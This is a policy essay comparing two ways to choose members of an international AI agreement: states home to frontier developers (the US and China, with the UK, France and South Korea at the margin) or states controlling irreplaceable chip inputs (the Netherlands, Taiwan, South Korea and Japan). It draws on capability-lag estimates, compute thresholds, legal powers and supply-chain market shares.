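# Choosing members for an AI agreement: states with frontier developers or states with chip chokepoints

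## Two ways of choosing the members of an AI agreement

Governments that want common rules for advanced artificial intelligence must first decide which governments need to take part. One way is to choose the states whose firms train the most capable AI models, which are the United States and China and, less clearly, the United Kingdom and France. Another is to choose the states whose firms supply something that advanced AI chips depend on and nobody else can supply: Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. These two lists share no members. An agreement between the United States and China would cover nearly all training of the most capable models but leave out all four chip states. An agreement among the four chip states would cover the most advanced chip factories, the machines inside them and most of the specialised memory, but leave out the United States and China, which lead in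 building the models.

Data on computing power, or compute, support the first half of this contrast. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, places the United States and China far ahead of everyone else in its *Geopolitics of AI*. Poleg added up estimated training compute by country from the group's database of notable models, and found that the two now account for nearly all of it. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* supports the second half, finding that a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip.

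Governments have already taken steps in both directions. After a summit in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents (Wu, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, Associated Press, 2026). According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), the two countries were also meant to share methods for testing models at a follow-up dialogue planned for Shenzhen in November. No chokepoint state is a party to this arrangement. Pax Silica, a US-led supply-chain grouping, comes closer to choosing states with chip chokepoints. Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* describes its membership as geared toward what each country can contribute.

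### Why a few states might be enough

A minilateral agreement is limited to the few states needed to achieve its purpose, rather than open to all. The political economist Miles Kahler coined the term "minilateralism" in 1992, according to *New Multilateralism* (2021). Naím popularized the idea in *Minilateralism*, a 2009 essay in *Foreign Policy*. He argued that talks among nearly 200 countries had stopped producing major accords, so negotiators should gather the smallest number of countries that could have the largest impact on a given problem. He called this the "magic number" and put it at about 20 for climate change, because the 20 largest polluters produced 75 percent of greenhouse gas emissions.

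The number could be even smaller for AI. The Cambridge researcher Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues that training the largest models takes so much money and hardware that international rules can focus on 5 to 10 of the biggest companies. A small membership also makes rules easier to revise, which matters when the technology changes quickly. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty to halt work toward AI that is substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They want as many countries as possible to join eventually, but they would start with an executive council of two, the United States and China, and limit how many parties must consent to a change.

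Naím expected uninvited countries to call such deals undemocratic, and answered that a deal could stay open to any country willing to accept its rules. *Debating "Minilateralism"* (2009), a reply on the international law blog Opinio Juris, complained that he and other commentators had all but ignored norms and legality. The complaint applies more strongly to chips than to emissions, because twenty polluters that agree to cut their emissions bind only themselves, whereas a few states that agree to withhold chips burden countries that had no part in the talks. Withholding chips may also harm diplomatic cooperation. A Carnegie Endowment analysis from late 2024 reports a worry among supporters of wide chip exports that countries such as India and the United Arab Emirates, then tentatively involved in joint work on AI safety, would abandon that work if Washington cut their access to compute.

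Naím's definition also doesn't specify what kind of "impact" should qualify a state for membership. His polluters qualify because they cause the problem, while the donor countries in his group for African poverty qualify because they control a resource that others need. The same choice arises for an AI agreement because of how developers build models.

### From chip to released model

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached at the time, and a frontier developer is a firm that trains such models. The developer's home state is the state with legal authority over it through its headquarters, its parent company or the place where it trains its models.

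American companies, above all Nvidia, design most AI chips, and TSMC makes almost all of them. TSMC depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds. The chips also need high-bandwidth memory, a stacked memory that lets them run at full speed. Two Korean companies and one American company supply most of it. Steps like these are chokepoints because one or a few firms supply them and others cannot replace those firms for years.

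The developer, or a cloud company that rents out computing power, installs the chips in a data centre. The developer then runs pre-training there, in which the model processes billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound and adjusts its internal connections to reduce its errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts, says that this takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Post-training follows, with narrower examples and feedback on the model's answers, and generally needs less computing power and more human labour. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The developer then releases the model, either as a service on computers it controls or by letting anyone download the model's "weights", the numbers that encode what it has learned.

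States can intervene at several stages. Belfield describes how domestic regulation might tighten in phases. He also describes a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without certified regulation could not import advanced chips. The table lists his measures by stage.

| Stage | What a home state can do | What a chokepoint state can do |
|---|---|---|
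| Chip supply | Stop a developer that breaks the rules from accumulating large numbers of chips | Refuse to export chips, or the machines and memory needed to make them |
| Data centre | Require usage reports and send auditors | Give each chip a unique identity and enter it in a registry, so that auditors can trace it |
| Training run | Require notice, a risk assessment and, in time, prior approval; halt a run that breaks the rules | Very little, unless the chips carry built-in controls |
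| Release | Require safety tests and withhold permission | Nothing directly |

The home state can act throughout the process, while the chokepoint state can act mainly at the beginning. Refusing to export chips limits new purchases, including replacements for worn-out chips, but does not affect chips already in place. Stanford HAI puts the world's existing AI computing capacity at the equivalent of 17.1 million Nvidia H100 chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) discusses two technical measures that might extend a supplier's control, physical limits on how many chips a buyer can link together and hardware that would let an outside party enforce rules remotely. Once a developer has published a model's weights, however, neither kind of state can recall them.

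A state with a chip chokepoint has wider geographic reach than a state that is home to frontier developers. The home state's authority covers firms and data centres under its jurisdiction, and a developer elsewhere can ignore it. If the Netherlands refuses to sell a lithography machine, the effect on a factory is the same in any country.

### The two criteria

One way to choose members is to include every state that could do what the agreement regulates, which here means the states with frontier developers. Any capable state left outside can carry on, and may even gain from the others' caution. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did nothing about the rest of the world, they think the next closest developer would reach the same point in perhaps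 a couple of years. These are rough guesses about a fast-moving field, but the gap between them supports the rule, since adding China does far more for the agreement than adding any third developer state would.

The chokepoint list follows a different rule, "include whoever could stop others from getting the means". The reason for this rule is that there are so few suppliers. Belfield compares AI chips with the goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons. Each of those goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three. A handful of governments could therefore, in principle, decide who gets the hardware for a frontier training run, even if they have no frontier developer of their own. Chatham House recommends that middle powers seek this sort of leverage by dominating one segment of the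 supply chain, and gives ASML as its example.

Both rules select states for what they can do, but neither guarantees that they will do it. The uncertainty is greater for the chokepoint rule. *Challenges to Chokepoints* defines leverage as the ability to alter or constrain the decisions of leading powers, and notes that nobody has tested empirically how far middle powers can exercise it. The developer rule has a more familiar problem, since it depends on restraint by the states with the most to gain from AI.

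The rules also suit different kinds of commitment. Under restraint, members limit their own developers, for example by capping the size of training runs or requiring approval before one begins. Under denial, members keep chips or chipmaking equipment from others. Developer states have a great deal to restrain, while chokepoint states have much less and mainly contribute the capacity to deny.

An agreement can restrict other countries' access to AI technology without limiting what its own members develop. The Carnegie Endowment describes a "strategy of control" that would confine leading AI technology to a small group of US allies, probably including Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea because of their roles in the supply chain. It would use export controls and licences, and American developers could keep training larger models. Supporters who worry about safety argue that fewer competitors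 would leave the United States more room for precautions, but the strategy does not require anyone to take them.

At the other extreme, *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* proposes a coalition of middle powers to deter any actor, including the superpowers, from building superintelligence. Such a coalition could not compete by building its own models. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* puts expected capital spending by five American technology companies at more than $700 billion in 2026 and judges that no group of middle powers could match investment on that scale. The coalition would have to rely on pressure, and chip inputs are among the few things its members have that both superpowers want.

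Restraint matters more to someone who mainly fears the most advanced developers, since they already have their chips, and denial matters more to someone who fears that a less careful country will catch up while the leaders wait. The MIRI Technical Governance Team, the group at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that drafted the treaty proposal, takes both fears seriously in a post defending it. The team pairs a halt at home with export controls on outsiders, and it names the United States and China as key members alongside countries "such as Taiwan and the Netherlands" that control links in the supply chain. This reasoning is sound as far as it goes, because denial gives members more time to exercise restraint, and restraint gives outsiders less reason to see the export controls as a bid for dominance. But combining the two also makes the agreement harder to conclude, because the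 founders must include states with quite different things to lose.

### How measurement changes the lists

Both lists depend on the test used to draw them up. Under a strict test of who leads, the developer list contains only the United States. Epoch AI reports that every model at the frontier of its capabilities index since 2023 has come from there, with Chinese models seven months behind on average. The list is longer under a looser test, such as the one in Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* (2026), which counts models trained with more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP, the number of arithmetic steps in a training run). Training on that scale can cost as little as hundreds of thousands of dollars, so the count can include countries whose firms are far from the frontier. It also assigns each model to the location of the main organisation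 behind it, which may differ from the location of the parent company or the chips.

The terms of the agreement also matter because they define "the regulated thing", and a lower compute threshold means that more states are needed. Scher and colleagues would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, while Belfield takes 10²⁶ FLOP as the emerging standard for extra scrutiny. DeepSeek-R1, a prominent Chinese model released in January 2025, used about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, according to an estimate cited by Scher and colleagues. That is above the first threshold but well below the second.

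The chokepoint list depends just as much on the definition used. *The Countries Behind AI's Chokepoints*, by the blogger subrishastry, gives the usual version: Taiwan for chips, the Netherlands for the machines, South Korea for memory, and Japan for materials and equipment. Emerging Technology Observatory's *Beyond TSMC and EUV* looks for inputs that come from only a few countries, and its example of a dominant group of suppliers adds Germany and the United Kingdom. This measure picks up inputs that buyers could replace, because a few countries can dominate a market in which many firms compete. Japan's place on the list is harder to judge than the Netherlands' for a similar reason, as it rests on a range of products rather than a single machine.

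Subrishastry's list also includes the United States, which dominates chip design software and is home to Nvidia. By the strict definition of a chokepoint, the United States therefore qualifies under both criteria. An agreement between Washington and Beijing would have some control over the chip supply. The four chip states acting alone would lack the design software and the leading processor designs.

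## Which states are home to frontier developers

A state could count as home to a frontier developer if a firm there has one of the best models, if its firms release many important models, if they train with the most compute, or if its government has legal control over a leading firm. These tests produce different lists. The table compares five candidates on the two tests that are easiest to quantify. The capability scores come from a September 2026 table by Epoch AI, whose Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmark results into a single scale. The model counts come from Stanford HAI.

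| State | Best score on Epoch's index, 1 September 2026 | Notable models, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 162.5 (Anthropic's Claude Fable 5) | 50 |
| China | 157.3 (Moonshot AI's Kimi K3) | 30 |
| South Korea | No model in the table | 5 |
| France | 142.5 (Mistral Medium 3.5) | 1 |
| United Kingdom | 157.1 (Gemini 3.7 Flash) if Google DeepMind counts as British; otherwise 116.8 (Stable Beluga 2, from 2023) | 1 |

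### Best capability score

If only the leader qualifies, the United States is the only state on the list. Epoch AI found an unbroken American lead in data up to December 2025. The September 2026 scores show that lead continuing, with OpenAI and Anthropic setting every new record between January and August.

Epoch measures how many months China's best models trail America's. For each day, it takes the best Chinese model available and finds the last time the best American model scored no higher, treating scores within one point as equal. The lag averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. It was longest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023.

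The same rule puts France more than a year behind. Mistral AI, a Paris company, released Mistral Medium 3.5 on 28 April 2026, which scores 142.5. OpenAI's o1, which took the lead in December 2024, scores 142.7 and so counts as equal. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took the lead on 31 March 2025 with 144.6, more than two points above Mistral's model. The American lead over Mistral therefore dates from then, and Mistral's model was about 13 months behind at release. Epoch gives Mistral's score a 90 percent interval of 139.7 to 145.3. If the other scores stayed the same, the lag would be 16 months at the bottom of that interval and 12 months at the top.

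A single release can change China's lag by months. In early July 2026, China's best model was Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, about seven months behind by Epoch's rule. Kimi K3 cut the lag to a little over four months when it came out on 16 July. No Chinese model had beaten Kimi K3 by 1 September, and the lag had grown back to about six months.

These figures are approximate because Epoch's scores change between versions of the index. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 156.6 in a dataset that Epoch AI published in May 2026 and 154.6 in September's, a drop of twice the margin that the rule treats as a tie. By the September scores, DeepSeek-R1 was about one month behind when it came out in January 2025, less than the four-month minimum in Epoch's older comparison.

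Government testers have found lags of a similar size. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind the frontier. The UK's AI Security Institute found a smaller gap on cybersecurity tasks, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026). Recent Chinese models with downloadable weights matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, whereas the lag was six to ten months through most of 2025.

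### Has the gap "effectively closed"?

Stanford HAI writes that the performance gap between the United States and China "has effectively closed". Its evidence is Arena, a website where people vote on which model gave the better answer. In March 2026 the best American model had a rating of 1,503 and the best Chinese model 1,464, a difference of 2.7 percent. Arena's ratings resemble chess ratings, so the percentage means little by itself. Under the standard chess formula, a 39-point lead means voters would prefer the American model about 56 percent of the time.

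Both findings can be right. Any strong model can answer many of the questions people ask a chatbot, so voters can rate two models almost equally even when one is months ahead on harder tests. Stanford HAI also cites an analysis by Singh and colleagues suggesting that developers can raise their Arena ratings by adapting to the platform. If a small difference on Arena is enough to put China level with the United States, it is hard to keep France off the list of states with frontier developers. Mistral's best model had a rating of 1,416 in March, only eight points below DeepSeek's and well above Meta's.

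The disagreement has continued through the year. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) based its headline on Kimi K3, which had beaten the leading American models in Arena's tests of front-end coding. A week later, the British and American institutes published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. On 41 tasks that involved exploiting flaws in browser software, it never managed to run code of the attacker's choice, the most serious outcome, while the leading models did so on 20 tasks on average.

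In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, put the AI gap between the two countries at around 3 percent, "the lowest on record". Stanford HAI had recorded a gap of 0.4 percent on Arena in February 2025, so China Daily must have been using a different measure. In *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) expected the gap to widen to as much as nine months because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one).

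For an agreement on restraint, a lag in months is more useful than a percentage because it shows roughly how long members could pause before a developer outside the agreement caught up. Measured in months, China is close enough to matter under every estimate above, and France is much further behind.

### Number of notable models

Ranking states by number of models gives a longer list in a different order. Stanford HAI counted 50 notable models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China, five from South Korea, and one each from Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom. South Korea, which is on the chokepoint list because of its memory chips, therefore ranks above France and the United Kingdom, the two European states that usually appear on the developer list.

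The data come from Epoch AI, whose staff choose the models by hand, using criteria such as advances in the state of the art, historical significance and high citation rates. Stanford HAI credits a model to a country if at least one author of the paper introducing it works at an institution there. A model whose paper has authors in two countries can therefore count twice.

"Notable" is a much lower standard than "frontier". The University of Illinois had three notable models in 2025, as many as Meta or Moonshot AI. LG AI Research produced four of South Korea's five, so the country's position depends heavily on one company. The count of notable models is better evidence of which countries have active developers than of which governments an agreement on the most capable models would need.

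### Training compute

An agreement could instead admit the states whose developers use the most compute. This criterion suits treaties that set a compute threshold, but the data are poor. Stanford HAI finds that American models use more training compute than Chinese ones, but says it cannot fully confirm the recent comparison because American developers have stopped reporting their figures.

Epoch AI estimates that training used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for xAI's Grok 4, 1.5 × 10²⁵ for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max and 2.3 × 10²⁴ for Mixtral 8x22B, a 2024 model from Mistral. It labels all three figures speculative. Of these models, the 10²⁶ threshold that Belfield discusses would cover only Grok 4, from the United States. A 10²⁵ threshold would add Qwen3-Max, from China, and the 10²⁴ limit in the treaty draft by Scher and colleagues would add Mixtral 8x22B, from France.

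Compute is also an imperfect guide to capability. Epoch estimates that GPT-5 used 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is below the higher threshold, yet it scores three points above Grok 4 on the index. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking, released four months after Grok 4, scored within a point of it using less than a hundredth of Grok 4's estimated compute. A list based on compute alone could therefore omit a state with a developer near the frontier.

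### Legal control: the British case

The United Kingdom's claim rests almost entirely on Google DeepMind. Google bought DeepMind, a London company, in 2014 and merged it with its Google Brain team in 2023. The combined unit is headquartered in London, but its parent company, Alphabet, is American.

Data collectors disagree about which country to list Google DeepMind under. Epoch AI's comparison of American and Chinese models lists Gemini under both the United States and the United Kingdom, while its May 2026 dataset lists Google DeepMind under the United States alone. Stanford HAI's tally by organisation includes DeepMind's work under Google, which had 12 notable models in 2025. The United Kingdom had only one notable model that year, so at most one of Google's 12 could have been counted as British.

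The United Kingdom's standing depends heavily on how Gemini is labelled. If Gemini counts as partly British, the United Kingdom was joint home to the world's highest-scoring model for about three weeks in late 2025, between the releases of Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 Pro. Otherwise, the best British model in Epoch's table is more than three years old.

A better question for an agreement is what London could legally order DeepMind to do. DeepMind has a registered company, offices and staff in Britain, so Parliament could require a licence for frontier research there, send inspectors and fine the company for breaking the rules. Existing laws reach only parts of this:

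- The National Security and Investment Act 2021 lets ministers block certain acquisitions or attach conditions to them. It covers some transfers of technology as well as company takeovers, but it came too late to undo the 2014 sale.
- The Export Control Act 2002 lets ministers restrict the transfer of sensitive technology abroad, including by electronic means. In principle, they could use it to keep model weights or research in the country.
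- Data protection law lets the regulator demand information and impose fines of up to 4 percent of worldwide turnover, though only over the handling of personal data.

None of these is a power to license training runs. Even a new law would have limited reach, because Alphabet could train Gemini in data centres outside Britain and give the work to its American staff. A British order could still delay the project by taking some of the company's best researchers off it, and the length of the delay would depend on how easily Alphabet could replace them. But the US government has authority over the parent company, so it could order the whole project to stop.

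DeepMind is therefore a weak reason to include the United Kingdom in an agreement on restraint that the United States has already joined. The UK's testing institute may be a stronger one. The government set up the institute in 2023 without legal power to demand access to models, but the joint assessment of Kimi K3 shows that it can produce useful evidence about a developer over which the UK has no authority.

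### France and South Korea

Mistral is an independent company based in Paris, so no foreign parent can overrule an order from the French government. But France has no developer close to the frontier, and it shares its authority with the European Union. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission enforces the rules for general-purpose models. It can request information, evaluate a model, restrict its sale in the EU and fine its provider up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. France would therefore have only some of the powers needed to carry out an agreement, and the other members would probably want the Commission involved too.

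South Korea is trying to create a frontier developer. In August 2025 its science ministry chose five teams, led by Naver Cloud, Upstage, SK Telecom, NC AI and LG AI Research, to build national models. The ministry offered them chips and data, planned to drop the weaker teams after regular evaluations, and set a target of at least 95 percent of the performance of leading foreign models. That target has the same weakness as the percentages from Arena, since a model could meet it on some tests and still be many months behind.

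The programme gives Seoul more influence than regulation alone would, because a government that supplies a developer's chips can attach safety conditions to them and take the chips back if the developer breaks the conditions. For now, though, South Korea has much less to restrain than the United States or China, so the case for including it as a developer state rests on what its firms may build later.

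### What a home state can order

A government's most direct power over developers is to license large training runs. It can also require testing before release. China's 2023 rules on generative AI, for example, require a security assessment and registration before a company launches a public service that could influence public opinion. The rules do not apply to a company that develops a model without offering it to the public in China, so they control release far more than training.

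Inspection matters because much of the relevant information is private. Stanford HAI reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the training dataset size or training time for several of their largest models. Epoch AI reports that leading closed developers do not always release their most capable models. Those models are missing from public rankings, and outside testers need the developer's consent to try them. A developer's home state could demand access while a model was still in internal use, so its membership is especially valuable to an agreement that covers development as well as sale.

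The work of inspecting AI developers depends on how many there are. Gul (2026) counts three frontier companies in the United States and dozens of strong developers in China in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*. If that is right, Beijing would have to supervise many more firms than Washington to give the same assurance, and a newcomer could reach the frontier before regulators paid it much attention.

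The penalties that back these powers vary widely. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, sets a maximum fine of 30 million won (roughly $20,000), which is trivial next to the cost of a frontier training run. The EU's maximum fine could reach billions of euros for a company the size of Google. A government can also suspend a licence or prosecute executives if its laws allow, and these threats may deter a rich developer more than a fine.

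All of this becomes harder when training takes place abroad. A home state can order a parent company to control its foreign subsidiaries, but its inspectors cannot enter a foreign data centre without the host government's permission. This is a smaller problem for the United States than for most countries. Its leading developers have American parent companies, and Stanford HAI counts 5,427 data centres there, more than ten times as many as in any other country. A smaller state's developer might respond to strict rules by training elsewhere.

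Published weights put a firmer limit on a home state's powers. Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 as a service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. On 23 July, UK AISI and CAISI released an assessment which found that the model's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting cyberattacks, and that it completed the simulated network attack in one of ten attempts. Neither the UK nor the US had authority over Moonshot AI, so only China could have ordered it to delay publishing the weights. Nearly all of the leading Chinese models in Epoch AI's comparison have downloadable weights, so China's powers as a home state are most useful before they are published.

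## Which states hold chip inputs that cannot be replaced

Buyers could replace some of the four chokepoint states' products much sooner than others. The Netherlands has the strongest claim to an irreplaceable input, followed closely by Taiwan, then South Korea, then Japan. This order follows from how companies build AI accelerators, the processors that do the arithmetic in training.

### How companies build an accelerator

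To make an accelerator such as Nvidia's Rubin, engineers first describe its circuits in code. Design software then turns the code into a layout of billions of transistors and checks it for errors. Nvidia owns no factory for advanced chips, so it sends the finished layout to TSMC.

TSMC starts with a wafer, a thin disc of very pure silicon, and coats it with photoresist, a liquid that changes chemically under light. A lithography machine then projects the pattern for one layer of the chip onto the resist. The finest layers need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. The best of the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light of 193 nanometres. A chemical bath then washes away part of the resist, etching machines cut the pattern into the material underneath, and deposition machines add new films on top. The factory repeats this cycle for dozens of layers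 over several months.

Memory makers meanwhile stack thin DRAM chips, the ordinary working memory of computers, and wire them together vertically to make high-bandwidth memory (HBM). In the last major step, advanced packaging, TSMC mounts the processor and the HBM side by side on a base with very fine wiring so that data passes between them quickly. TSMC calls its main version of this process CoWoS.

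The table gives the leading suppliers at each step. The shares for design software, materials and packaging are approximate.

| Step | Leading firms | Share of supply | Nearest substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator design | Nvidia (United States) | Over 60% of the world's AI compute | Google, Amazon and AMD (United States); Huawei (China) |
| Design software | Synopsys and Cadence (United States), Siemens (Germany) | Roughly three quarters between them | Empyrean (China), for parts of the work |
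| Wafers | Shin-Etsu and Sumco (Japan) | Roughly half | GlobalWafers (Taiwan), Siltronic (Germany), SK Siltron (South Korea) |
| Photoresist | JSR, Shin-Etsu and Tokyo Ohka Kogyo (Japan) | A large majority of advanced types | Dongjin Semichem (South Korea) |
| EUV lithography | ASML (Netherlands) | 100% | None; older DUV machines for some work |
| Etching and deposition | Applied Materials and Lam Research (United States), Tokyo Electron (Japan) | A majority between them | AMEC and Naura (China) |
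| Fabrication | TSMC (Taiwan) | 72.5% of contract chipmaking revenue, second quarter of 2026 | Samsung (South Korea), Intel (United States), SMIC (China) |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea) | 50% and 33% of revenue, second quarter of 2026 | Micron (United States), with 18% |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC (Taiwan) | Most of the work on leading AI chips | ASE (Taiwan), Amkor and Intel (United States) |

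### A test for irreplaceability

Whether an input can be replaced depends on its suppliers' market share, but also on how long outsiders would need to build a substitute and whether buyers could get by with older equipment in the meantime.

If one state's firms supply a fraction *s* of the market, the remaining suppliers must multiply their output by 1/(1 − *s*) to replace them. The others would have to produce about one and a half times as much as before if that share were 34 percent, and ten times as much if it were 90 percent. If it were 100 percent, there would be no other suppliers to expand production.

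The recent helium shortage was a loss near the bottom of that range. Qatar produced 34 percent of the world's helium, which chip factories need, until the war in Iran halted production there in early 2026, according to Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* (2026). *TSMC, 3분기 순이익 68.7% 증가…6분기 연속 사상 최대* (박, 2026) reports that TSMC still earned record profits in the second and third quarters. Chipmakers may have used up stocks or outbid other buyers, so the episode does not prove that they could manage without Qatar forever. But it suggests that controlling a third of the supply of a common gas is not enough to create a chokepoint.

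China's near-monopoly on gallium and germanium appears to be a weaker chokepoint than its market share suggests. Chinese companies supply almost all of the world's gallium and germanium, two minerals used in some semiconductors. Stimson Center reports that Chinese exports of germanium to Taiwan fell to zero between 2022 and 2024, yet Taiwan still makes about 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, the chips that process data.

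An agreement that withholds an input mostly gains delay, so it matters how long a buyer would need to replace that input. The members gain very little if the buyer can find another supplier within six months, but a substitute that takes ten years to build might not be ready until after the agreement has ended.

Older equipment is a particular concern with AI because a developer can often replace a few fast chips with many slow ones, though this uses more electricity and costs more. Better algorithms also let developers do more with old chips. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) cites these reasons and widespread smuggling to argue that chips are not a permanent chokepoint. Its main example is DeepSeek, which built highly competitive models despite limits on its access to chips.

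This is a good argument against expecting a cut-off to stop AI development altogether, but a weaker one against the chokepoint list. Smuggled Nvidia chips are still made by TSMC, so smuggling shows that people can evade export controls, not that anyone has found another supplier. Developers with more chips can use efficient algorithms too, and Chatham House itself accepts that export controls limit the compute available to Chinese companies.

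### The Netherlands: one firm and no rival

ASML passes the share test completely and the time test almost as clearly. *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026) notes that each machine has more than 100,000 components and that ASML relies on 5,100 suppliers. ASML shipped its first early EUV tools in 2006, but chipmakers did not begin commercial production with EUV until 2019.

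Low and colleagues use that history to estimate when China might catch up. They count only large-scale commercial production, because a machine can make a few working chips in a laboratory long before a factory can depend on it. They start from an estimate of the late 2030s for Chinese EUV and the mid-2030s for immersion DUV, the best of the older machines, which focus light through a layer of water. In 2024 ASML's chief executive estimated that China was 10 to 15 years behind, which gives a similar range.

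This method is limited because it relies on a single company's history. China might need less time than ASML did, because it knows that EUV works and roughly how ASML built it, and the Chinese government is spending heavily. The analyst Dylan Patel predicted in March 2026 that China would have fully domestic DUV tools and pre-commercial EUV tools by 2030. His prediction is more optimistic about China, but useful EUV machines could still be many years away, since ASML's tools spent 13 years in the pre-commercial stage.

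The latest evidence from China does not yet weaken the Dutch position. ORF Middle East, a think tank, cites a Reuters report from December 2025 that China had built an EUV prototype. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) reports that the prototype had still produced no chips by August 2026. China publicised its progress again in October, but *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) judged that China still had a long way to go.

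Another Chinese machine, Xizhi, avoids EUV by drawing circuits directly on the wafer with a beam of electrons. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* explains that it is too slow to replace ASML's machines in mass production, because the beam draws point by point while an EUV scanner projects a whole pattern at once. The electron beam is still useful for prototypes and for making masks.

China has made more progress with DUV. It began mass-producing immersion machines in July 2026, according to an unnamed source quoted by Potkin in *Exclusive-China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says*. "Mass production" may be too strong, since James puts the target at five machines a year, compared with 130 for ASML. At that rate, China would need about 36 years to build as many DUV machines as the roughly 180 it imported between 2021 and 2024. *China's first home-grown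 immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026) describes the change more cautiously, as a move towards limited commercial deployment.

The Netherlands also largely passes the test on older DUV equipment. A factory can use immersion DUV to make chips down to the 7-nanometre generation by printing a layer in several passes, though this takes longer and causes more defects. (Names such as "7-nanometre" no longer describe a physical measurement, but smaller numbers still mean denser and more efficient chips.) Low and colleagues put ASML's share of immersion DUV at 98.7 percent, so a buyer who cannot get its newest machines usually has to ask ASML for older ones. The main exception is the equipment that Chinese factories already own, which can keep making 7-nanometre chips.

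ORF Middle East proposes that Japan, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and India jointly build a rival to ASML, using Japanese materials, Korean factories, Emirati money and Indian engineers. It describes this as a decade-long programme, so even success would not change the chokepoint list for many years.

### Taiwan: a factory that others are trying to copy

TSMC's share of contract chipmaking reached a record 72.5 percent in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026) reports shares of 5.9 percent for Samsung and 5.4 percent for SMIC, China's largest chipmaker. By the formula above, the rest of the industry would have to produce about 3.6 times as much as it does now to replace TSMC.

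That understates the problem for AI, because the total includes simple chips for cars and household appliances. Stimson Center's figure of 90 percent for the most advanced logic chips is more relevant. At that share, factories elsewhere would have to expand tenfold to replace Taiwan's output, and they would struggle to do so quickly. Taiwan has more than 300 semiconductor companies close together, covering every stage from design to testing, and Stimson Center argues that this concentration of skills and equipment is hard to reproduce. Customers seem to have little choice for now. *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* (Chen, 2026) reports that TSMC has become more explicit about the bargaining power its technology and scale give it.

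SMIC, the obvious Chinese substitute for TSMC, increased its revenue by 20 percent in a single quarter, but the reasons for that growth make it weaker evidence about AI chips. 蘇 (2026), in *台積越吃越多！全球晶圓代工產值創新高 市占72.5%稱王*, attributes the growth to early stockpiling by consumer electronics makers, demand for supporting chips for AI servers and networks, and a shortage of flash memory. Demand for the main AI processors instead kept TSMC's 5-nanometre and 3-nanometre production lines full.

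SMIC's most advanced process is still at 7 nanometres, a stage TSMC reached in 2018. By the third quarter of 2026, 69 percent of TSMC's wafer revenue came from more advanced processes, including 8 percent from its newest, at 2 nanometres. SMIC can still make useful AI chips at 7 nanometres, and Stanford HAI finds that Huawei, which designs its own accelerators, supplies a small but growing share of the world's AI compute. For older technology, Taiwan is therefore easier to replace than the Netherlands, because a Chinese firm can offer a poorer version of what TSMC sells. But SMIC cannot expand its 7-nanometre production much without more advanced DUV machines, which it has to import from ASML until Chinese toolmakers can supply them.

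TSMC's factories in Arizona are a better substitute in quality, since the same company runs them. Production began there in 2025, and by early 2026 one of six planned factories was operating, reportedly with a high proportion of working chips. The Trump administration wants domestic factories to meet 40 percent of American demand for advanced chips by the end of Trump's term, but Taiwan's government has called it "impossible" to move 40 percent of its chip capacity to the United States.

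These factories make the world less dependent on Taiwan but no less dependent on TSMC. This matters for an agreement between states because the US government has direct authority over factories on American soil. If all six were running, Washington would control more of TSMC's output and Taiwan's government would control less. Only one is operating, so Taiwan is still by far the more important location.

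Taiwan is also important for packaging. When production in Arizona began, wafers for advanced AI chips still had to go back to Taiwan for CoWoS packaging. But packaging may be easier to spread around than fabrication. TSMC has turned to another company for help with CoWoS, according to 三立新聞網's *台積電Q3營收再創佳績 CoWoS再找「這家」當幫手！* (2026), and Amkor and Intel already do advanced packaging.

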